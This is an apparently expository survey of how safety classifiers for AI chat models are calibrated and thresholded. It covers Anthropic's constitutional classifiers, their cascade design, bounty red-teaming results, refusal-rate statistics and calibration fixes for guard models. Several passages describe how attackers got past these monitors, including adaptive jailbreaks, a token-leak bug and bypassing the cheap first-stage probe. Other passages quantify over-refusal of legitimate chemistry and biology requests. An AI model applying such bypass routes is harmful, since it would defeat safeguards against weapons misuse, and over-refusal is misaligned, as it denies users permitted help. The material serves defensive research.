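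### Whether calibration is the right goal

Some researchers would give up on calibration here and aim for worst-case robustness, meaning that a determined attacker cannot find a working attack with reasonable effort. Average recall doesn't measure this either. If a classifier catches 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success. Real attackers also learn from their failures. Fomin cites a 2025 study by Nasr and others in which the researchers got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Developers therefore need people who try to defeat the whole system, as in the red-teaming of constitutional classifiers.

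Calibration can't replace testing against jailbreaks, and Liu and colleagues warn that it should not be the sole criterion for deploying a guard. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on ordinary traffic and still fail against the first jailbreak someone tries. Another could block nearly every attack even though its scores are badly calibrated.

The reason to keep the scores is that they may rank attacks above most harmless traffic even when the attacks fall below the threshold. On Llama 2, Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK caught 11% of one attack family at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless requests, and all of it at a threshold that flagged 7.6%. The other 89% of these attacks therefore scored between the two thresholds. An operator could have found them by also reviewing the requests in that range, which would have added about 22,000 reviews per million harmless requests.

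A language model that Biswas prompted to act as a detector missed 80.5% of the injections without harmful wording, but it usually scored them higher than harmless documents (AUROC 0.909). The threshold was too strict for this set of documents, since it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones instead of the intended 1%. Lowering the threshold, or reviewing the documents that score just below it, should catch more of the attacks.

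The three small detectors offer no such remedy for these injections. Their AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Even after Biswas reset their thresholds on harmless documents of the same kind, they missed 96% to 100% of the attacks. Reviewers who started with the highest-scoring documents would do little better than by picking documents at random, and with one detector they would do worse.

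The classifier's ranking can be good for one family of attacks and useless for another, so an operator can't assume it will hold for a new kind of attack. To find new kinds, the operator needs a signal that doesn't depend on the classifier's score. Piet and colleagues tested whether a suspicious prompt could make a chatbot answer other questions already known to be harmful. This check missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, more than their retrained detector did, but it found some new kinds of attack that the detector had missed.

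## Constitutional classifiers and how their thresholds are set

Anthropic runs constitutional classifiers alongside its Claude models to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its researchers have published how they choose the thresholds and how often paid attackers got past the resulting systems.

### From a constitution to training data

A constitution is a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote one for chemical weapons. It forbade content about obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, and allowed content about high-school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. It also allowed content about making a fake ID and planning an assassination, because these classifiers screen only for chemical weapons, so a low score doesn't mean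 a request is safe in general.

A language model with no training to refuse then wrote questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals. Sharma and colleagues expanded the set by translating and rewording the examples and adding known jailbreaks. They then fine-tuned Claude models on these examples and on harmless material from contractors. To change the policy, developers edit the constitution and generate new data.

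Each example takes its label from the category it was written for, so nobody has to vote on individual examples. But a generated example can end up outside its intended category, which makes the label wrong. For the chemical-weapons version, the researchers left out examples from automated attacks because the supposedly harmless ones resembled the forbidden categories closely enough to make the training data noisier.

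Training on data generated from the allowed list improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers learned to recognise the kind of harmless requests that limit how low the thresholds can go. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the constitution for the version deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 also had a middle category between prohibited and clearly permissible uses, for uses that could be permissible but are relevant to the threat.

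### Thresholds in the first version

The first version had two classifiers. One read the user's message, and the other scored Claude's answer after every token and could stop it partway. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying, and none got all ten answered with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

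To make a usable version, the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, one for each classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on refusals. On WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate in longer conversations, and the system could refuse at most 5% of single questions. On OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, the classifiers could add at most 5 percentage points to the refusal rate.

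The resulting system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in a test set, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so sampling error could shift the estimate by roughly 0.17 points in either direction.

The errors were concentrated in chemistry. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of 1,000 ordinary chemistry conversations, on top of the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. They also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues attribute them mainly to the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

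### A million exchanges through the cascade

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with the exchange classifier described earlier, which was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation. To reduce this, they built a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens everything and sends suspicious cases to a more accurate one. In the final system, the lightweight classifier is a linear probe on the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The more accurate one is an external classifier, a separate language model fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

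The researchers tested this system for a month from December 1, 2025 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At these rates, a million exchanges would divide as follows:

| Outcome | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Allowed on the probe's score alone | 945,000 |
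| Escalated, then allowed | 54,500 |
| Escalated, then refused | 500 |

The system allows about 99% of the 55,000 exchanges that the probe escalates. If it refused all of them, it would refuse 110 times as many exchanges. The probe can have a low threshold because its false alarms use some computing time but don't block anyone by themselves.

For an escalated exchange, the system combines the logits of the two classifiers:

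z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe's logit is 2 (a score of 0.88) and the external classifier's is −4 (0.02). The final logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, which gives a score of 0.33. At a threshold of 0.5, the system would allow the exchange. If the probe's logit were 4, the external classifier's would have to be below about −4.9, a score of less than 0.01, for the system to allow it. The external classifier can therefore override the probe, but the higher the probe's logit, the lower the external classifier's must be.

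Combining the probe with the external classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, they agreed less about which exchanges looked most harmful than two external classifiers did. Averaging their scores stopped more attacks than using either alone, and equal weights were close to the best choice.

Averaging two classifiers' logits can detect attacks well but still give a poorly calibrated probability. Suppose half of all exchanges are harmful, and two calibrated classifiers each give one exchange a logit of 2. If their evidence is independent, Bayes' rule adds the logits, giving 4, or a probability of 0.98. Averaging them gives 2, or a probability of 0.88, which would be correct only if the second classifier added no new evidence. Since the evidence from the probe and the external classifier overlaps only partly, their average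 tends to understate the evidence when they agree.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost of a cascade as:

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

Here f is the share of harmless traffic that goes on to the second stage. In an intermediate version of the 2026 system, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second, and f was about 10%. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that total. Using a probe for the first stage makes its share of the compute almost zero. The formula ignores harmful traffic on the assumption that there is very little of it, so a large increase in attacks would raise the compute needed.

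The 2025 study also found that a cascade could perform slightly better than its stronger classifier alone. If the two classifiers make different mistakes, a weak first stage can clear harmless requests that the second would have wrongly flagged. But this advantage may disappear against attackers, according to the study. Someone who can reliably get a low score from the probe avoids the stronger classifier entirely. In the example above, 945,000 exchanges never reach the stronger classifier.

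In the intermediate version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first of the two thresholds low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own red-teaming, and set the second to produce a chosen refusal rate.

### "Calibrated" to a refusal rate

Cunningham and colleagues use "calibrated" to mean that they set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. A classifier calibrated in this sense may still produce scores that do not match the frequency of harmful content.

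To set a threshold that flags 0.1% of conversations, an operator scores a collection of conversations, ranks them by score and places the threshold just below the top 0.1%. With 10,000 conversations, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. If that score is 0.62, the operator doesn't need to know whether 62% of conversations with that score are harmful, because only the order of the scores matters.

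This method needs no labels, fixes in advance how many refusals users will see, and allows a fair comparison between classifiers whose scores use different scales.

However, a threshold set using a small sample may miss the target refusal rate. If ten of 10,000 conversations score above the threshold, the true refusal rate on similar conversations could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.17%. With a million conversations, this uncertainty would be small.

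Refusal rates on real traffic also differ from those on WildChat. Cunningham and colleagues set both their version of the older two-classifier system and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's own traffic, the older system refused 0.073%, almost twice the exchange classifier's 0.038%.

A fixed refusal rate can also be the wrong goal when traffic changes. Suppose a system refuses 500 exchanges per million, of which 100 are harmful, and an attack then raises the number of harmful exchanges to 600 per million. If the operator keeps the old threshold, refusals will rise, as they should. If the operator raises the threshold to restore the rate of 500, at least 100 harmful exchanges per million will get through, even if the classifier ranks every harmful exchange above every harmless one.

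Developers decide how many refusals to accept by weighing the downsides of blocking too much or too little, and they can decide differently for different models. Anthropic describes an adjustable "safety margin" of mostly harmless requests that its cybersecurity classifiers block as a precaution. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

### Openings that harmful and harmless exchanges share

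The probe scores an exchange while Claude is still writing, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues explain the difficulty with two exchanges that share a harmless opening. The first is labeled 1 because it later turns harmful, and the second is labeled 0 because it stays harmless.

Ordinary training applies the log loss at every token. During the shared opening, the probe has seen the same text in both exchanges, so it must give both the same score s. Its combined loss at that point is:

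−log(s) − log(1 − s)

This is lowest when s = 0.5, so training pushes the score of a harmless opening towards 0.5.

Half of the training exchanges that begin this way become harmful, so 0.5 is a calibrated forecast of how such an exchange will end. ProbGuard, described earlier, trains a guard to make this kind of forecast. But a system that stops harmful answers must detect whether anything harmful has appeared yet. The forecast also depends on how common harmful exchanges are in the training data.

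While training the first version's output classifier, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced each token's score with the highest score so far in the answer. This matches how the system works in practice, since it cannot take back a decision to stop an answer. But only the highest-scoring token then influences training, which can make training unstable.

The 2026 probe uses two other changes. The first is to average the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

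z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 12, the average is −3. The high logit alone would give a score above 0.999, but the average gives a score of about 0.05. Harmful text should produce high logits for many tokens in a row, so its average should still be high.

The second change gives more weight to tokens where the probe's averaged logit is high:

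w_t = e^(z̄_t) / Σ_k e^(z̄_k)

loss = Σ_t w_t × (log loss at token t)

The general formula divides each logit by an adjustable number, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1. The effect is easiest to see in an exchange with just two scored positions, an opening with a logit of −4 and an ending with a logit of 4:

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
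| Harmful | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 2.02 | 4.02 |

With equal weights, the two cases have the same loss. But in the harmful exchange, the probe worked as the developers want, giving the opening a low score and the ending a high one. In the harmless exchange, it raised a false alarm that would have stopped the answer. The new weights make the loss almost zero for the harmful exchange and double it for the harmless one.

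The weights also determine which label has more effect on the score of an opening shared by a harmful and a harmless exchange. Suppose the opening's logit is 0, and the ending's logit is 4 in the harmful exchange and −4 in the harmless one. The opening's weight is then 0.018 in the harmful exchange and 0.982 in the harmless one. The harmless label counts about 55 times as much, so training lowers the opening's score.

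The probe can't reduce its loss by scoring everything low. If both parts of the harmful exchange had a logit of −4, they would have equal weights and the loss would be 4.02.

In tests on the red-teaming exchanges, smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most. With both changes and activations from every layer of the model, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Averaging over many more or many fewer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

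### Whether the score is still a probability

With ordinary log loss, if 30% of cases with the same evidence are harmful, the average loss is lowest at a score of 0.3. The new weights remove this property because the score now also determines how much each case counts. The shared opening gets a score near 0 even if half of the exchanges that begin with it turn harmful, so an early score of 0.01 doesn't mean that 1% of such exchanges will end in harm.

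The classifier's score on an unfinished exchange might be closer to the probability that the text so far is already harmful. But the training labels don't record where the harm begins, so they can't be used to confirm this. To check, an operator would need people to label unfinished exchanges.

Other parts of the design also make the score less like a probability. The 2025 study trained its probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. The 2026 experiments used another classifier's scores as the probe's training labels. In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and needs only one stored number. The resulting scores differ slightly from those the probe learned to produce.

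It is safer to treat the probe's score as a ranking, which is enough to set a threshold by refusal rate. If the score were instead a probability calibrated at every token, given all the text so far, at least half of the exchanges stopped when it first reached 0.5 would have ended up harmful. A ranking doesn't guarantee this, and the operator can't use it to estimate how many of the 54,500 escalated but allowed exchanges were harmful, since that requires probabilities.

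### What the red-teamers found

Cunningham and colleagues offered up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks that could get a protected model to answer eight forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer by checking how many of the key details in an unprotected model's answer it contained. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if more than five of its eight answers earned at least half of the unprotected model's score.

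| System | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals in real traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older two-classifier system | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

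Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and none of them got it to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The final system has the lowest rate, but this is weak evidence that it is the most robust because the rate rests on a single vulnerability. If it and the older system were equally robust, and their 14 vulnerabilities fell at random among their combined queries, the final system would have one or none about 15% of the time. There is somewhat stronger evidence that the newer designs as a group are better. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a gap this large in their favour 4% to 5% of the time.

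The queries in these calculations weren't entirely comparable. The systems protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the cascades. The rate also depends on how people attack, since someone who sends thousands of nearly identical failed attempts lowers it without making the system safer.

The results from the reward programme are also limited evidence about the most capable attackers. In the programme, no single attack on the cascade without a probe drew answers to all eight questions that were about as detailed as an unprotected model's. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The footnote doesn't concern the final system, but the main evidence for the final system's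 robustness comes from the same kind of programme.

Red-teaming results also apply only to the threshold that was tested. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an earlier public challenge in which 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four answered all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average. Anthropic warned that its deployed system might be less robust, partly because it had a lower target for false alarms.

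A well-chosen threshold doesn't help if the software around it fails. In the first reward programme, one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports a much larger gap in protection, in which the classifiers were not running.

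### Why a refusal rate is not a false-alarm rate

The final system's 0.05% is the share of all traffic that it flags for refusal, whether rightly or wrongly. With π for the share of traffic that is harmful, the refusal rate is:

refusal rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate

The same 500 refusals per million exchanges could mean very different things:

| Harmful exchanges among the 500 refusals | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Share of refusals that are correct |
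|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.050% | 0% |
| 250 | 250 | 0.025% | 50% |
| 450 | 50 | 0.005% | 90% |

If harmful traffic is rare, the refusal rate is in effect an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. It does not measure how many refusals are correct, which an operator can find out only by having people review a sample.

Accounts of the system often confuse the refusal rate with the false positive rate. Anthropic's summary gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", and an article from United Nations University calls it a false positive rate. Even the paper labels the 0.1% WildChat target a false positive rate in one appendix chart. The confusion makes little difference to the estimated false alarm rate, which can't be much higher than 0.05% of harmless traffic. It would be a more serious mistake to assume that every refusal is an error, or that every harmless user faces the same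 small risk of being refused.

False alarms may be concentrated among a few users, as the first version's results on chemistry suggest. Suppose 250 of the 500 refusals are false alarms, all in 1,000 exchanges with biologists. The average false-alarm rate would be 0.025%, but the system would refuse a quarter of the biologists' exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, but they don't report the final system's false-alarm rate on such requests.

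Measuring a false-positive rate requires some standard for what is harmless. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another Anthropic monitor, in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. When the standard is another classifier, such figures measure agreement between the two models and don't count mistakes that both make.

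The older system appears in the literature with two refusal rates, 0.38% and 0.073%, because they come from different versions and different measurements:

| | 0.38% | 0.073% |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Sharma and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Forbidden content | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| How the thresholds were set | Most jailbreaks caught within limits on refusals | 0.1% refusals on WildChat |
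| What the figure counts | Refusals added to Claude's own | All refusals by the classifiers |
| Where it comes from | Sample of 5,000 conversations | First week of real traffic |

The first figure counts only added refusals, which leave out exchanges that Claude would have refused anyway. Counting everything the classifiers flagged would give at least 0.38%, so the difference in counting can't explain why the first figure is higher. Differences in thresholds, forbidden content and traffic are more likely causes.

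Anthropic's summary reports an 87% fall in refusals, which compares 0.38% with 0.05%. Measured against 0.073%, the fall is about 32%. The final system refuses more traffic than the cascade without a probe, at 0.050% compared with 0.036%. Cunningham and colleagues presented that cascade as the production system in an earlier abstract of the same paper, which is why some accounts give 0.036% as the refusal rate. Adding the probe cut the computation needed to about an eighth, but this comparison does not show that it reduced refusals.

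## Correcting scores and training on borderline cases

An operator who needs scores that behave like probabilities can correct the output of a finished classifier. This takes little effort, but the usual corrections keep the scores in the same order, so if a harmless request scores higher than a harmful one, it will still do so after the correction. To change the order, developers have to change the training data, the training objective or the way the classifier computes its score. They can also train the protected model to write answers that are easier to classify.

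### Three corrections to a finished classifier

Liu and colleagues tested three corrections on guard models. Each one changes d, the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits. The new score is then the usual 1 / (1 + e^−d).

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, called the temperature. With z_y for the logit of label y:

p_new(y) = e^(z_y / T) / Σ_k e^(z_k / T)

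For two labels, this replaces d with d / T. A difference of 4 gives a score of 0.98, but at a temperature of 4 the difference becomes 1 and the score falls to 0.73. Temperatures above 1 move scores towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence, while temperatures below 1 move them towards 0 and 1. The operator picks the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled examples.

Contextual calibration needs no labels. The operator gives the guard an input without content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. To remove the bias, the operator divides each label's probability by the probability that the guard gave it for the blank input, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

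p_new(y) ∝ p(y) / p_blank(y)

Batch calibration estimates the bias from real inputs instead. It divides by b(y), the guard's average probability for label y over a batch of M unlabelled inputs:

p_new(y) ∝ p(y) / b(y), where b(y) = (1/M) × Σ_i p(y | x_i)

Written in terms of the logit difference, the three corrections are easy to compare:

| Correction | New logit difference | What the operator needs |
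|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | d / T | Labelled examples |
| Contextual calibration | d − d_blank | One input without content |
| Batch calibration | d − log(b / (1 − b)), where b is the batch's average score | A batch of unlabelled inputs |

Temperature scaling changes how far apart the scores are. The other two corrections shift every logit difference by the same amount, which has the same effect on verdicts as moving the threshold.

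### What a temperature leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling divides the logit difference by a positive number, which never changes its sign, so every score stays on the same side of 0.5. Verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 therefore stay the same, as do the false-alarm and miss rates. The division also keeps the cases in the same order, so the risk-coverage curve does not change.

| Logit difference | Original score | Score at T = 4 | Score at T = 9 |
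|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Temperature scaling changes verdicts at thresholds other than 0.5. If an operator keeps a threshold of 0.9 after applying a temperature of 4, the classifier flags only content that originally scored above 0.9998. To get the old verdicts back, the operator has to lower the threshold to about 0.63.

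Temperature scaling also changes which cases fall inside a fixed band of scores. After scaling with a temperature of 4, a review band from 0.3 to 0.7 includes everything that originally scored between 0.03 and 0.97. The security analyst's request described earlier, which scored 0.99, would now score 0.76 and still fall outside the band. At a temperature of 9 it would score 0.62, and a reviewer would see it. The operator could have sent the same cases to review by widening the band on the original scores, but the scaled scores may give a better idea of how many cases in the band are harmful.

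### How well the corrections worked

Hu fitted one temperature to each of six general-purpose models, using half of the Safety-Flag items, and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half. The ECE figures are averages over 20 random splits.

| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 6.0-fold |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 5.0-fold |
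| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 4.1-fold |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 3.5-fold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 3.2-fold |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 2.8-fold |

Every temperature was well above 1, which confirms that the models were overconfident. The correction did nothing for their accuracy.

Liu and colleagues got much smaller improvements on dedicated guards. They fitted each temperature on the 450 prompts of XSTest and applied it to other datasets. The table gives each guard's average ECE on prompts:

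| Guard | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.291 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.241 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.213 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.217 | 0.295 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.287 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.213 |

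No correction brought any guard's average ECE below 0.10. Temperature scaling did somewhat better on responses, where it lowered the average for eight of nine guards. MD-Judge's ECE rose from 0.114 to 0.145. MD-Judge had not been overconfident, so pulling its scores towards 0.5 probably made it too unsure.

Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the examples used to choose the temperature. Hu's examples came from the same benchmarks as the test items. When Liu and colleagues similarly fitted temperatures on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data, the original Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuard's test prompts fell from 0.286 to 0.199, compared with 0.260 using the temperature from XSTest. Pooling the benchmarks may also make Hu's figures look better. For an operator, a hundred labelled examples of real traffic would probably be more useful than a larger public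 test set.

### Why contextual calibration failed on WildGuard

Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards but raised WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.241. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a score of 0.005, so the correction adds about 5.3 to every logit difference. A prompt that scored 0.02 now scores 0.80, and at a threshold of 0.5 the guard flags everything that originally scored above 0.005.

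The results on individual datasets fit this explanation. WildGuard's ECE fell almost to zero on SimpleSafetyTests and on HarmBench's undisguised requests, where every prompt is harmful. On OpenAI's moderation data, where 69% of prompts are harmless, its ECE rose from 0.338 to 0.587. The correction assumes that a blank input should score 0.5, but a blank message is harmless, so WildGuard's original score near zero was correct. The assumption may be reasonable for tasks where neither label is a natural default.

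The same shift helped the Llama Guards because they miss far more than they wrongly flag. On WildGuard's test prompts, Llama Guard 2 missed 43.6% of harmful content and flagged 3.6% of harmless content. Raising its scores lowered its ECE on those prompts from 0.268 to 0.153 but increased it on OpenAI's data from 0.137 to 0.394.

On jailbreak prompts, all of which seek harmful content, contextual calibration lowered the ECE of every guard whose scores it raised, including WildGuard. Only Aegis-Guard-Defensive got worse. It scores a blank prompt at 0.706, so the correction lowered its scores, and its ECE rose from 0.404 to 0.545. An improvement on a set containing only attacks is therefore weak evidence that the scores have become better probabilities.

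Batch calibration worsened average ECE for all six guards when they classified prompts. It shifts the scores as if a typical batch should be split evenly between the labels. On HarmBench's undisguised requests, WildGuard correctly gave nearly everything a high score, and the correction lowered those scores, raising its ECE from 0.063 to 0.306. On ordinary traffic, the correction would make scores too high. If the average score in a batch is 0.01 because almost everything is harmless, it adds 4.6 to each logit difference and turns a score of 0.05 into 0.84.

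### Different training data for different false alarms

*HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes two kinds of false alarm. A boundary false alarm occurs on a harmless prompt that shares its topic and vocabulary with a harmful one, such as a question about defensive malware analysis. A baseline false alarm occurs on an ordinary request, far from any forbidden topic, that has some feature the guard associates with harm, such as an aggressive tone or unusual formatting. The developers wrote different training data for each problem, because even thousands of ordinary homework questions would not teach a guard that a question about fire accelerants can be harmless.

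To reduce false alarms on borderline prompts, they used a language model to generate prompts in pairs. The policy's entries on arson, for example, list terms that criminals and investigators both use, such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern", along with the legitimate uses closest to the crime. The model then wrote a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart that kept the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but had a different purpose. The harmless version took one of nine angles, including legal, historical and forensic ones, and was not allowed to ask for operational detail. Since "accelerant" appears under both labels, the guard can't classify a prompt by that word alone.

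To reduce baseline false alarms, the developers wrote harmless prompts in 17 general areas, such as education, programming and creative writing. Some of these prompts innocently use role-play or claims of authority, which are common in jailbreaks. The finished dataset has about 1.26 million prompts. Of these, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a policy line, and 17% are from the general areas.

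The developers also applied disguises such as encodings and fictional framing to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that a disguise would not itself signal harm. They kept each pair of prompts, with all its variants and translations, in the same part of the data. If the guard had been trained on a harmful prompt and then tested on its harmless counterpart, the result could have reflected familiarity with the topic.

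The smaller HaloGuard model (0.8 billion parameters) averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven English benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other open guards. This is weak evidence for the two-part design, because the guards also differ in their policies, base models and amount of training data. HaloGuard's largest gains were on ToxicChat and WildGuard's test prompts, and its developers had based the wording of their own prompts on the training portions of both datasets. Some of the advantage may therefore come from familiar phrasing.

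The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. It was 4.3% on the seven benchmarks, but a table of results by language gives 22.1% for English, with a miss rate of 0.3%. If the English result comes from the same test as the results for other languages, the guard's false-alarm rate is about the same in Chinese, Japanese and Korean (22.5%) as in English. The large gap described earlier would then remain only for Indic and Southeast Asian languages.

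These error rates do not show whether the scores are calibrated. The developers set a separate threshold for each of the guard's labels, so it can catch more in high-risk categories and flag less in areas with many legitimate uses. Like Anthropic's refusal targets, these thresholds do not require calibrated scores.

### A loss that penalises overconfidence more heavily

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) includes calibration in the training objective. It addresses guards that judge prompts and responses well but fail when the same harm appears in another format, such as a log of an AI agent's actions. On ATBench, a set of such logs, the smallest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 9.8 out of 100 and an ECE of 0.492.

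The researchers took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each as a conversation, as logs of a single agent and as logs of several agents working together. They then trained the small Qwen3Guard model on all the versions. One part of the training loss rewards correct labels, and another encourages the model to represent versions of the same case in similar ways. The calibration part compares two numbers. The first, c, is the guard's confidence in the label it chose for one version of a case. The second, r, is the average probability it gives the correct label on other versions that have the same label:

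loss = 0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

If c is 0.95 and r is 0.60, the guard is more confident than its performance on the other versions justifies. Gaps of up to 0.05 add no loss, so the loss is 0.2 × (0.35 − 0.05)² = 0.018. Swapping the two values gives a loss of 0.009. Pham and colleagues penalise overconfidence twice as heavily because an underconfident guard can pass the case to a reviewer, while an overconfident one acts on its mistake.

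The target r is a rough substitute for accuracy. Each training batch contained two versions of a case, so r usually came from a single other version. The formula also doesn't depend on whether the guard's chosen label is correct. If the guard is 95% confident in the wrong label for one version and gives the correct label 95% probability for the other, c equals r and the calibration loss is zero, so only the other parts of the loss can correct the error.

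Even so, the loss greatly improved calibration on formats the guard had not trained on. DynaBench and PolicyGuardBench test whether a guard can tell when a conversation or an agent's actions break a rule supplied with each example.

| Test set | ECE without the loss | ECE with temperature scaling instead | ECE with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 0.264 | 0.224 | 0.079 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 0.381 | 0.207 | 0.100 |
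| DynaBench | 0.254 | 0.123 | 0.059 |

The F1 scores with and without the new loss differed by at most about two points. Temperature scaling had the same weakness as in Liu and colleagues' tests, because the researchers chose the temperature on their own synthetic data and applied it to unfamiliar formats. Thermometer, a method that trains a separate model to predict the temperature, came closer to matching the new loss, with an ECE between 0.09 and 0.13.

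On eight ordinary tests of prompts and responses, the finished guard and the original Qwen3Guard model had almost the same average ECE. The evidence that the training loss helps is therefore limited to new formats, and the tests do not show that it helps with ambiguous prompts.

Pham and colleagues also chose a confidence cut-off that let the guard decide at least 80% of cases in their development data. On the three new test sets, the guard trained without the loss decided 34% to 42% of cases at its cut-off. With the loss, it decided 73% to 78%, so an operator could predict the number of reviews much better. But F1 on the cases decided automatically was lower with the loss (75.0 versus 87.5 on ATBench). A guard that decides more cases usually decides harder ones too, so this comparison does not show which version's confidence scores better separate mistakes from correct decisions.

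### Scoring how well each label explains the text

The guard model in *Safety Reconstructed*, LLaDA-Guard, reverses the usual calculation. Most guards take a text and predict a label. LLaDA-Guard takes each label in turn and measures how well it predicts the text:

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

The score is 1 / (1 + e^−s), so s plays the same role as the logit difference in other guards.

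LLaDA-Guard uses a masked diffusion language model, which is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. It hides about 15% of the tokens and computes the log probability of the hidden ones under each label. It then scales the result up to the length of the whole text and averages over three random selections of tokens. For example, if it hides 3 of 20 tokens, their log probabilities might add up to −4.0 under "unsafe" and −4.6 under "safe". Multiplying the difference of 0.6 by 20/3 gives s = 4 and a score of 0.98.

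When LLaDA-Guard judges a response, it sees the whole prompt and predicts only words from the response. An alarming prompt can therefore affect the verdict only by changing how well each label predicts those words. In the test that paired safe responses with safe and unsafe prompts, the verdict changed in 6% of cases, compared with about 30% for WildGuard.

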